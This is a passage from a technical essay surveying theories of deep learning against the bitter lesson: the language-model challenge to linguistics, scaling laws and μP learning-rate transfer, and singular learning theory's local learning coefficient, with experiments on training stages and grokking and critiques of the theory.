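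Mathematical theories also make convenient assumptions. Hoogland acknowledges that a direct theory of gradient descent is very hard, so singular learning theory uses an idealised Bayesian process instead, and researchers then check whether its predictions hold in real networks. This resembles the old study of ideal agents, but that work had no trained networks to check its predictions against.

### If the general method changes

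Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. If something replaces today's networks altogether, theories of those networks could end up describing obsolete systems. MIRI's work on ideal agents was protected against this because it assumed nothing about the design of future AI. Theories that start from trained networks are less protected, and how much less depends on what they assume.

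The coarse laws of training assume a network that learns by following gradients. Singular learning theory assumes a model with continuous parameters and treats training as if it were Bayesian updating. Computational mechanics assumes a random process and a system that predicts it well. The theory of natural latents assumes that observers model the same world and that several parts of that world carry the same information. The theorems about capable agents assume that an agent performs well across a wide enough range of tasks.

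Only the coarse laws and singular learning theory depend directly on how present systems learn. Even they might still apply after the change Sutton expects, since a system that learns from experience can still be a network trained by gradient descent. Changes of architecture may matter less than one would think. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on vision tasks when computation, data and training recipe are matched. Two quite different architectures for generating images also produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. However, all these networks learned by gradient descent, so the results don't show what would happen without it.

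Thermodynamics remained useful after the steam engine because Carnot's formula is about heat and applies equally to turbines. But that generality also means the formula can't predict when a particular boiler will burst. Similarly, a theory of AI that assumes very little about the system will probably still apply in the next paradigm, but it may explain little about any one model.

### Linguistics after language models

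Linguists already had a detailed descriptive theory when language models arrived, so linguistics is a harder test than steam. Generative linguistics, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, describes a language as a system of formal rules and structures. Its followers have long argued that children hear too little to work out such a system from nothing, and must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Binding principles, for example, explain why "him" can't refer to John in "John saw him". Island constraints explain why nobody asks "What did Mary meet the man who bought?"

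In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, first circulated in 2023, Piantadosi (2024) argued that networks had overturned this tradition. Language models learned fluent grammar by predicting text, without built-in binding principles, island constraints or any of the other principles that generative linguists had called necessary.

Piantadosi went further and claimed that a trained model *is* a theory of language. Imagine a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r or as 1/r². The physicist could write

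F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

and fit α to measurements of the force F. If the best value is close to 0, the inverse-square law wins. Fitting a parameter and choosing a theory are then the same act, and a language model does this with billions of parameters. Piantadosi admits that nobody deeply understands the resulting representations. He compares the field to medicine at the time when people knew that lemons cured scurvy but didn't know why.

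That is a large concession, because the physicist knows what α = 0 means before taking any measurements, and nobody knows in advance what the parameters of a language model mean. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that prediction is not explanation, since Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles also predicted the planets fairly well. They add that similar behaviour can have different causes, as when planes and birds both fly but only planes burn jet fuel. Katzir (2023) likewise rejects language models as theories of how people handle language.

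*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) distinguishes three things a language model might model: what people do with language, what they know about it, and how they acquire it. The models' fluency is mostly evidence about what people do with language. The dispute about innate principles concerns acquisition, where the quantity of data matters. Kodner and colleagues estimate that a child encounters at most ten million tokens a year. At that rate, a child would need 30,000 years to encounter the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on. Piantadosi answers with a study in which models learned most features of syntax from 10 to 100 million words, or about one to ten years' worth. Kodner and colleagues doubt that the usual tests can distinguish knowledge of grammar from statistical shortcuts.

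Generative grammar has clearly lost as a way of building language software, but it has done much better as a description of language. Futrell and Mahowald, who study language models professionally, insist in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that the models don't replace linguistic theory. Their experiments depend on categories that linguists worked out over decades, and they say that anyone who discarded these categories would have to reinvent them. They also reject the view that no theory people could understand can account for complex behaviour.

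Their defence relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, which explains and predicts even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in their heads consistently matches this belief, yet we predict what people will do from their beliefs all the time. A rule of grammar could be real in the same way, in a brain or in a network. If so, a simple theory can be true of a mind with messy workings, which the complexity claim seems to deny.

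Still, the success of language models did some damage to linguistics. The claim that no learner could acquire grammar without certain innate principles describes learners, so engineering success can count against it. How strongly the models count is debatable, given how much text they are trained on, but Futrell and Mahowald think they show that the biases needed for learning language can be softer and more general than many generative linguists supposed. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, also grants part of Piantadosi's critique. One of the two weak points Chesi identifies is the idea of simplicity in Minimalism, Chomsky's later programme, so the theorists' own taste was part of the problem.

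The argument that descriptive theories escape the bitter lesson therefore has a gap. Contests between methods of building AI systems are evidence about any theory of what a learner *must* have, including the theorems about capable agents. Unlike the claims about innate grammar, these theorems have proofs, so a capable agent without the required contents would have to break one of their assumptions. It would then be fair to ask whether those assumptions describe the systems people build.

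### From the learning process to the concepts learned

How much the complexity claim challenges a theory depends largely on how much of the world's complexity the theory has to include. It least challenges theories of the learning process, which take the data as given and describe how fast the loss falls or how tightly the data constrain the parameters. These quantities depend on the data, but perhaps often only through a few numbers.

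Other theories describe what a system must do to predict the data, whatever its architecture. For instance, to predict text with nested brackets, a system must keep track of how many brackets are open. Such a theory can be exact when the theorist knows the process that generates the data. Nobody knows that process for ordinary language, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the open problems of their field.

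The bitter lesson applies most to theories of the concepts a network learns. These theories concern whether a network represents trees, people or promises, and whether another network would represent them in the same way. Sutton told researchers to give up simple accounts of space, objects and multiple agents, which are concepts of this sort. Simon and colleagues have a similar ranking, which divides the study of deep learning into a physics, a biology and a psychology. They put a model's goals under psychology, the level farthest from their own mathematics. That is awkward for AI safety, where people often most want to know a system's goals.

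## Coarse laws of training

Simon and colleagues proposed learning mechanics in April 2026 and revised the proposal that November. They want it to predict how aggregate quantities change during training, but it would not describe the circuit that a particular network uses to add numbers. It would focus on typical cases, whereas classical learning theory put more weight on guarantees that hold even in the worst case. Its proponents hope it will eventually replace much of the trial and error in setting up training, help developers design datasets, and give safety research firmer foundations.

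They base their argument on five kinds of evidence: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which huge networks become simple, empirical laws, rules for choosing training settings, and behaviour that very different systems share.

### Small networks, infinite networks and shared behaviour

In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A single matrix could compute the same function, but several layers learn differently from one. The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, whose product should equal a target s. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so if both start near zero, learning is slow at first and then speeds up. If both start at 0.1 and the steps are tiny, the product gets halfway to a target of 4 after about 0.75 units of training time, and halfway to a target of 1 after 2.3 units. A single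 parameter would take about 0.7 units in both cases. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations for larger networks of this kind and found that the networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, one after another. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

Theory also becomes easier when layers contain very many units, because it can describe the whole population instead of each unit. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a "student" network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a "teacher" with three. When the experimenters multiplied the student's output by 30, its units barely moved in training, because tiny changes to many units were enough to reduce the loss. Theorists call this lazy training. In rich training, which occurred when they multiplied the output by 0.1, the units had to move much further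 and gathered around the teacher's three directions. The best-known early theory of infinitely wide networks, the neural tangent kernel, covers only lazy training, in which a network never learns new features. A later version scales the output down further and allows rich training.

Many theorists suspect that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a grid of points approximates a smooth surface. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It would be false if finite size had some general benefit that nobody could get another way.

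One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. The loss (w − 3)² has a curvature of 2, and with a learning rate η of 0.1, each step of gradient descent reduces the distance to the minimum by a fifth. If the curvature were 21, each step would overshoot and land 10% farther away on the other side, so training would diverge. The limit on the curvature is 2/η, which is 20 here. In real networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. It stops rising because overshooting pushes the parameters towards flatter regions, but theorists can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

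Evidence for shared behaviour includes that different image generators produce nearly identical pictures and that different networks form similar internal representations. Datasets also share patterns. In many languages, word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. If very different systems behave alike, the explanation can't depend on the details that differ between them, so there is more hope that it is simple.

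### Scaling laws

Scaling laws have a simple mathematical form. Within a family of architectures, the final loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. For data, a common form is

L(D) = L₀ + A × D^(−γ)

where D is the number of training tokens and L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Researchers fit L₀, A and γ to measurements. Suppose that L₀ = 2, A = 1 and γ = 0.3, with D in billions of tokens. The loss is then 3.00 after 1 billion tokens, 2.50 after 10 billion, 2.25 after 100 billion and 2.13 after a trillion. Each tenfold increase in data halves the distance to L₀, so a developer who had paid only for the three smaller runs could have predicted the result of the largest.

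Developers use these laws to plan. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 120 billion tokens and used a curve of this form to extrapolate to 500 billion. Scaling laws also help developers divide computation between a larger model and more data. A common rule is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a billion-parameter model. In the bitter lesson, Sutton recommends methods that improve with computation, and a scaling law lets a developer calculate the size of the improvement without a theory of grammar or of anything else the model learns.

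Nobody has established why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent γ. *thoughts on learning mechanics* points out that predicting the exponent would be a strong test of a theory, because it depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together. Predicting it could also help settle whether the smooth curve is made up of many small jumps, in each of which the model abruptly learns one ability.

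*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes such a prediction for the case where performance is limited by the amount of data. Its formula uses two statistics of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Both plausibly matter, because faint long-range correlations show up only in a large dataset, and the gain in predictability measures how much a model could benefit from longer context. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched measurements on two types of language model, each trained on a set of simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is impressive, although both datasets are tiny by the standards of current models.

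Another derivation starts from Zipf's law, a power law for word frequencies. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) shows which assumptions lead from Zipf's law to power laws for vocabulary growth, then for the information in a passage, and finally for the loss. It does not explain why the information in human language should grow as a power law.

### Copying a learning rate from a narrow network

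Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate. A developer can try dozens of learning rates on a small model but not on a very large one, and the best rate for the small model may be badly wrong for the large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate for a simple image classifier changed roughly tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192 units.

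Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting learning rates and initial weights to a network's width. They are meant to ensure that one training step changes the activations by about the same amount at every width. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, multiplied by weights:

h = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + Wₙxₙ

The initial weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and the typical size of the sum grows only as √n. Initial weights of about 1/√n therefore keep the size of h about the same as the width grows. Updates need a stronger correction because they tend to push h in the same direction instead of cancelling. Adam, the usual variant of gradient descent for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the inputs are about 1 in size and the changes all push h the same way, h changes by about nη. With η = 0.001, h changes by 0.1 at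 width 100 but by 10 at width 10,000. μP makes the learning rate for hidden layers proportional to 1/n, so the wider network uses 0.00001 and h again changes by 0.1.

The embedding layer turns each token into a vector by looking it up rather than by summing n inputs, so μP keeps this layer's learning rate constant as n grows. μP also gives the last layer smaller initial weights, of about 1/n, and changes a scaling factor in the attention heads.

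*Tensor Programs V* uses an analogy to explain why a tuned learning rate then transfers. If the sum of n independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 is multiplied by c, the result has a typical size of 1 when c is 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.01 for n = 10,000. If c is written as α/√n, the right α is 1 in both cases. The scaled sum approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, so the best α also approaches a fixed value. Under μP, a network similarly approaches a fixed limit as it gets wider. All sufficiently wide networks then have nearly the same loss at a given base learning rate (the rate before any adjustment for width), so the best base rate for one is close to the best for another.

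In one test, the researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the pretraining. According to Microsoft's *µTransfer*, researchers at OpenAI helped with the tests. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) lists extensions of the method to other optimisers and architectures. Soufiane Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate transfers, but only for linear networks.

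μP came out of abstract mathematics about infinite networks, yet it is on the bitter lesson's side. It contains no knowledge of language or images, and it becomes more valuable as models grow, because a badly tuned run wastes more computation.

### Deriving the rate or measuring it

The derivation of μP lets the width go to infinity while the number of training steps and the dataset stay fixed, and it assumes that updates line up fully with the activations. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that none of these assumptions holds in practice. They identified four differences between μP and standard practice, and trained transformers of up to about a billion parameters with all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate gave standard practice essentially all the benefit of μP, while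 most of the other changes added little. Lowering a single learning rate for every layer as width grows protects the hidden layers but makes the embedding layer learn much too slowly, which also makes training unstable.

Zhou and colleagues compared an extended version of μP with a power law fitted to the best learning rates in small runs, which requires no such derivation. Under this law, the best rate falls by 22% when the data double and by 14% when the model's size doubles. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, and the fitted rate gave clearly better test scores than the extended μP at both sizes. They also found almost no benefit from choosing separate rates for different parts of the network. This is hard to reconcile with the importance of the embedding layer, though Kalra and Barkeshli found that the layer affected the stability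 and predictability of training more than the final loss.

In the larger experiment, a formula found by measurement did better than derivation, which would probably not surprise Sutton. The formula is still a coarse law of training, so the result supports the idea that simple laws exist, even though it is evidence against relying on current derivations.

### Replies to the sceptics

Theorists have worked on neural networks for decades without producing a general theory. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes a setback from 2016, when Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit randomly labelled data. A network that can do this is flexible enough to memorise almost anything, so classical theories, which attribute success on new data to limited flexibility, can't explain why it works. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that theorists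 now have far more phenomena to measure, and that other sciences also took decades to mature.

They concede that the networks theorists understand are very primitive compared with language models. They answer that a theory of one part of training can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, as scaling laws and μP already are.

Some sceptics expect AI to understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to work this out suddenly and by itself, but that forecast may not hold for long. Their better argument is that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand, unless they trust AI to oversee itself. They would need one even if AI discovered the theory.

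Another objection is that people care about a model's behaviour, which a theory of parameters and gradients is too low-level to capture. Simon and colleagues respond by dividing the field into a physics, a biology and a psychology, in which learning mechanics is the physics and interpretability the biology. They hope that learning mechanics will help interpretability by explaining how mechanisms form during training, much as evolution explains why organisms have their organs. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies a limit, because nobody can work out an animal's anatomy, let alone its intentions, from the laws of mechanics.

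*Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, argues that Simon and colleagues make a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. Learning mechanics doesn't try to explain the algorithms that any particular network has learned, so it can't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. The reviewer sees few practical results apart from rules for scaling hyperparameters, which people could also find by experiment or with toy models. Engineers had told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind was not useful for large language models.

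The reviewer softened the verdict days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After more reading, the reviewer realised that μP had grown out of earlier research on how signals travel through wide random networks, rather than being one brilliant person's isolated achievement. At least one tradition in the field had therefore made cumulative progress and predictions that were confirmed. The reviewer still considered a full theory of why networks generalise and which features they learn "far from established", and agreed with a commenter that μP is not itself relevant to safety.

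### A theory of data or a theory of learning

Theorists may have been studying the wrong thing, the learning process rather than the data. A commenter on the original review argued that the theory of learning is now fairly impressive but explains little about the most advanced language models, so the missing complexity is probably in the data. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where understanding single neurons helps to show how much of the brain's complexity must lie in their organisation.

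The reviewer was not persuaded, because theory was already sophisticated in 2016 and the experiment with random labels had already shown that an explanation of generalisation must refer to what the network is asked to learn. The commenter had also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method does better than the others across all conceivable data, so a method can succeed only if it suits the data it is given. The reviewer replied that this makes the learner as important as the data, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of text. The reviewer also saw no reason to expect more from a theory of data if a theory of learning had proved useless in practice.

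Simon and colleagues want both theories, and the evidence so far suggests that the balance between them depends on the question. μP adjusts a learning rate to a network's width without using information about the data, but Cagnetta and colleagues needed statistics of the text to predict a scaling exponent.

Neither result is close to a general theory of data. Although sympathetic to the programme, *thoughts on learning mechanics* reports no satisfying theory so far. The closest candidate it identifies is the single-index model, in which the correct output depends on only one direction in the input. The commenter on the review gave an example of what is missing. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows a principled way to work this out from the loss functions of the three tasks. Correlations averaged over a whole body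 of text won't settle it either. A theory that did would need to capture something of what the tasks are about, the kind of content Sutton considered too complex for simple theories.

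## The local learning coefficient

Two networks can reach the same loss even if one has memorised its examples and the other has found a rule that covers them. A scaling law does not distinguish between them. Singular learning theory describes a solution by its loss and a second number, the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters near that solution. Like the coarse laws of training, λ does not describe what a network has learned, but it may reveal when the network's internal structure changes.

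### The volume of good settings

Take a parameter setting w* at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. They fill a volume V(ε), which shrinks as ε does. Watanabe proved that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. If m = 1, the logarithm drops out. In that case, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, it takes about λ extra bits to specify the parameters closely enough to halve an already small error.

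The table gives four examples with two parameters, u and v, which both range from −1 to 1. The minimum loss is always zero.

| Loss | Area where the loss is below ε | λ | m | Shrinkage of the area as ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | πε | 1 | 1 | 100 times |
| (u + v)² | about 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | about 10 times |
| u⁴ | 4ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | about 3 times |
| u²v² | 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | about 6 times |

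For u² + v², the good settings form a disc of radius √ε. The data constrain both parameters, and each contributes 1/2 to λ. For (u + v)², the loss depends only on the sum, so the good settings form a strip, and moving along the strip doesn't change the loss. For u⁴, the parameter v is unused, and the loss depends so weakly on u near zero that u contributes only 1/4.

The loss u²v² is the most like a neural network. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input by u and its output by v, and the correct output is always zero. The unit does no harm if either weight is zero, so the good settings form a cross. Writing δ for √ε, the area where |uv| is below δ is

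4 × (δ + ∫ from δ to 1 of (δ/u) du) = 4δ × (1 + ln 1/δ)

The long arms of the cross produce the logarithm, which is why m is 2.

Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different parameter settings always give different behaviour and the data constrain every direction in parameter space. With two parameters, the loss near a minimum then resembles u² + v², and with d parameters the learning coefficient λ is always d/2. Neural networks are singular (not regular), so their λ can be much lower. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces Watanabe's theory as Bayesian statistics "broad enough in scope to encompass deep neural networks".

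λ is not a measure of sharpness. The loss au² + bv² has λ = 1 for any positive a and b, because curvature changes the constant c and leaves the exponent alone. Lau and colleagues also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, which isn't true of curvature.

For more complicated losses, resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, gives new coordinates in which the loss is locally a product of even powers. If a coordinate has power 2k in the loss and power h in the volume factor from the change of coordinates, it gives the candidate (h + 1)/(2k) for λ. The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The loss u²v² needs no change of coordinates, and both u and v give 1/2. For u² + v², substituting v = ut turns the loss into u²(1 + t²) and the area element into |u| du dt, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = 2/2 = 1.

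This calculation is very hard for real networks. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026), mathematicians have exact values only for special cases such as deep linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer. The paper gives upper bounds for a wider class of networks with one hidden layer.

### Accuracy against simplicity

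The volume matters because a posterior spreads its probability over regions of parameter space. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight the posterior gives it before rescaling, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. Watanabe's free energy formula states that, to leading order,

F = n × L + λ × ln n

where n is the number of data points and L is the average loss at the region's best setting. The logarithmic term comes from the volume. A setting whose average loss is ε above the minimum makes the data less probable by a factor of about e^(−nε), so settings with ε far above 1/n hardly count. The remaining settings fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln n.

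Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one, and a λ lower by 5. Then

F(simple) − F(accurate) = 0.01n − 5 ln n

With 3,000 data points, the difference is 30 − 40 = −10, and the simple solution is about 23,000 times as probable as the accurate one under the posterior. With 5,000, the difference is 50 − 42.6 = 7.4, and the accurate solution is about 1,700 times as probable. The difference changes sign near n = 4,170. A less accurate solution can therefore have a higher posterior probability because many more settings achieve it, and then lose its lead quite suddenly as the data accumulate. Theorists call such a switch a phase transition. The formula leaves out a constant for each solution, and if the two constants differed by 3, the switch would move by about 340 data points.

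The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, uses d/2 in place of λ. In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao compared the two values in linear models whose free energy has an exact formula. The criterion was wrong by (d/2 − λ) ln n, as Watanabe's theory predicts.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead perturb a trained network at random and see how much the loss rises. If the volume grows exactly as ε^λ, and a random sampler visits settings with probability proportional to e^(−nβε), the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the measured average by nβ therefore recovers λ:

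estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The procedure has four steps.

1. Start at the trained parameters w*.
2. Set β to 1/ln n. This flattens the posterior, so the sampler explores more widely than it would with β = 1.
3. Move the parameters repeatedly by the rule

   new w = w − (s/2) × [nβ × gradient of the loss + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance s

   where s is the step size and a small batch of data supplies the gradient. The term with γ acts like a spring that pulls the sampler back towards w*.
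4. Average the losses along the way and apply the formula.

Each move follows Langevin dynamics, which amounts to gradient descent with added noise and a pull back toward the trained weights. For a million data points, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise in the loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. Each move takes about as much computation as a training step, so people can, at least in principle, run the method on any network they can train.

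Deep linear networks provide the best check, because their exact λ is known. The estimates matched it closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new images. The training loss could not distinguish most of these runs, because it fell to zero in them. The true λ is unknown for ResNet18, so only comparisons between the runs mean much.

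The estimator also replaces a fixed neighbourhood of w* with the spring, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this leaves λ unchanged under suitable conditions. In practice, the sampler can diverge, move too slowly, or escape to a better solution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) treats the estimates as valid for ranking solutions but warns that correct values can be hard to obtain. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), fixed sampler settings did not transfer to a new network, where they gave an estimate of 157 ± 57. Sampling only one block of that network gave a stable 147 ± 2, but sampling a single inactive unit gave a negative estimate, even though λ cannot be negative.

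### Stages and specialists in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ while they trained two small transformers. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They divided its training wherever the λ curve levelled off, and then looked for changes within each stage:

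- Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which.
- From step 900 to 6,500, it learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions.
- From step 6,500 to 8,500, some heads came to attend to the previous token.
- From step 8,500 to 17,000, induction heads formed. These complete repeated patterns: after "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, they help to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.
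- After that, the researchers found no significant change.

The other model, with about 50,000 parameters, received example inputs and outputs from a random linear function and had to predict the next output. At first it ignored the examples and predicted zero, but between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. From then until step 320,000, λ fell. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while many weights in its last normalisation layer went to zero.

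The match between the stages and the model's abilities is encouraging, since λ was computed without using any information about induction heads. Repeated training runs gave similar stages, and measures of curvature did not reveal the boundaries in the regression model. But the researchers chose the boundaries first and then searched many different measures for explanations, so some matches could be coincidences. They also did not prove that changes in λ cause changes in structure. The falls in λ are puzzling because, under the free energy formula, a typical transition lowers the loss but raises λ. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full account of these stages is still missing.

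In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated λ for one attention head at a time by holding all the other weights fixed. In the same kind of language model, they grouped the heads automatically by the shape of their λ curves, and the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with a low λ tended to follow simple algorithms, such as induction or matching brackets, and heads with a high λ had memorised more of the common token sequences.

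They then changed the data used to measure λ. Computer code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected induction heads to have a higher λ on code than on ordinary text, and the memorising heads to have a lower one. Both expectations were correct. Two induction heads had nearly the same λ on ordinary text, but one had a much higher λ on code. When the researchers disabled that head, the model's predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

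This is better evidence than the stages, because λ pointed to a difference that another method then confirmed. It also depends only on the ranking of heads, which Wang and colleagues trust more than the values. Later work developed the idea into susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data, and applied them to models with billions of parameters.

### Grokking

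Some networks reach perfect accuracy on their training data early, do badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly start to generalise. Researchers call this grokking. A common task for studying it is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 53, the answer to 30 + 40 is 17.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units from 100 random starting points and estimated λ using only training data. On average, λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data rose sharply, while training accuracy hardly changed. However, average curvature tracked the transition about as well, and diverged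 from λ only after the network had generalised.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ. Their formula for a generalising solution with K hidden units is K(3p − 1)/2, and the measured λ grew in proportion to both K and p. But the formulas don't establish that memorising has the higher λ. For the network above, the generalising formula gives 80,896 and the memorising formula gives at most 27,136. These values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the hidden weights fixed and counts only the output weights. A trained network that effectively used fewer hidden units would also have a lower λ than the generalising formula gives. The evidence for a fall in λ therefore comes from the experiment.

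Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada took the hypothesis from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. The time they took to grok was weakly related to the change in free energy, in the predicted direction. In a second kind of toy model, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

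A prediction about linear networks was more accurate. For a network that passes 100 inputs through a bottleneck of r units to 100 outputs, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². Lakkapragada's fitted curve included the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², which have the predicted shape but coefficients about 13% too small. In small autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct them, λ rose almost perfectly in line with the dimension of the data, although no theorem had predicted this.

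### Too little data for the limit

Watanabe's formula describes what happens when the amount of data grows without limit and the network stays the same size. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) doubted that such a result could explain much, because classical theory already guarantees good results for many learners in that limit. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of several of the experiments above, agreed in the discussion that the limit was a major open question. Murfet thought only experiments could settle it, and said the formula had worked surprisingly well with modest amounts of data in small models. It was unknown whether the formula would remain useful for large language models.

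Another of Lakkapragada's experiments shows how the limit can mislead. Polynomials are regular models, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrower range. Lakkapragada's suggested explanation, that different polynomials coincide on a restricted range, fails because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. More likely, some coefficients barely affect the output. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the term x^100 is never larger than about 10^(−30). Changing its coefficient by 1 would alter the squared error by less than 10^(−60), so it would take more than 10^60 data points for the change to affect the posterior noticeably. The theorem is correct, but no experiment could use enough data for it to apply to that coefficient.

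Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, develops this objection. Vaintrob argues that the amount of data needed to guarantee the formula may grow exponentially with the size of the network. The theory also requires exact degeneracy. Consider the loss

(u + v)² + 0.000001 × (u − v)²

Strictly, λ is 1, because the data constrain both directions. But at any tolerance well above 0.000001, the good settings form a strip and λ appears to be 1/2. Real networks are full of approximations, so in the true limit they may be regular and uninteresting, while the degeneracy researchers measure is only approximate.

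Vaintrob's most damaging example is a weight matrix written as a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a clear prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns, are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger. In trained networks, the singular values tend to decline gradually, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the hundredth is still 16% of the first and the thousandth is 6%, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero. Vaintrob reports that the theory then incorrectly predicts how the free energy grows with n.

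Modular addition is another problem case. Vaintrob cites an analysis in which each hidden unit behaves like a random draw from a fixed distribution, and no single singular point determines the free energy. This account also gives each hidden unit a fixed number of degrees of freedom, so it fits the growth of λ with width that Cullen and colleagues measured as well as their own formula does. Their measurement therefore can't be used to distinguish the two.

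Vaintrob still values the experiments and has worked on some of them. The estimator measures how the average loss responds to random disturbance, which physicists would call a heat capacity. That response can be informative whether or not a singularity explains it. On this view, Wang and colleagues' comparison of attention heads is still evidence that the measurement is useful, but only weak evidence that Watanabe's limit describes the network.

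### Simple for the model

A low λ makes a solution easy for a particular model to reach. It doesn't make the solution simple in any wider sense. Skalse illustrated this with an artificial way of parameterising polynomials that meets the theory's assumptions but favours implausible functions. Lau and colleagues responded with an even starker example, a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x)

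Let f₁ be a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and let f₂ be a table of random values. The model equals f₂ at w = 0, where the squared error grows as w^16 and λ is 1/16. It equals f₁ at w = 1, where the error grows as (1 − w)² and λ is 1/2. If both functions fit the data equally well, the posterior would concentrate on the random table as the amount of data grew.

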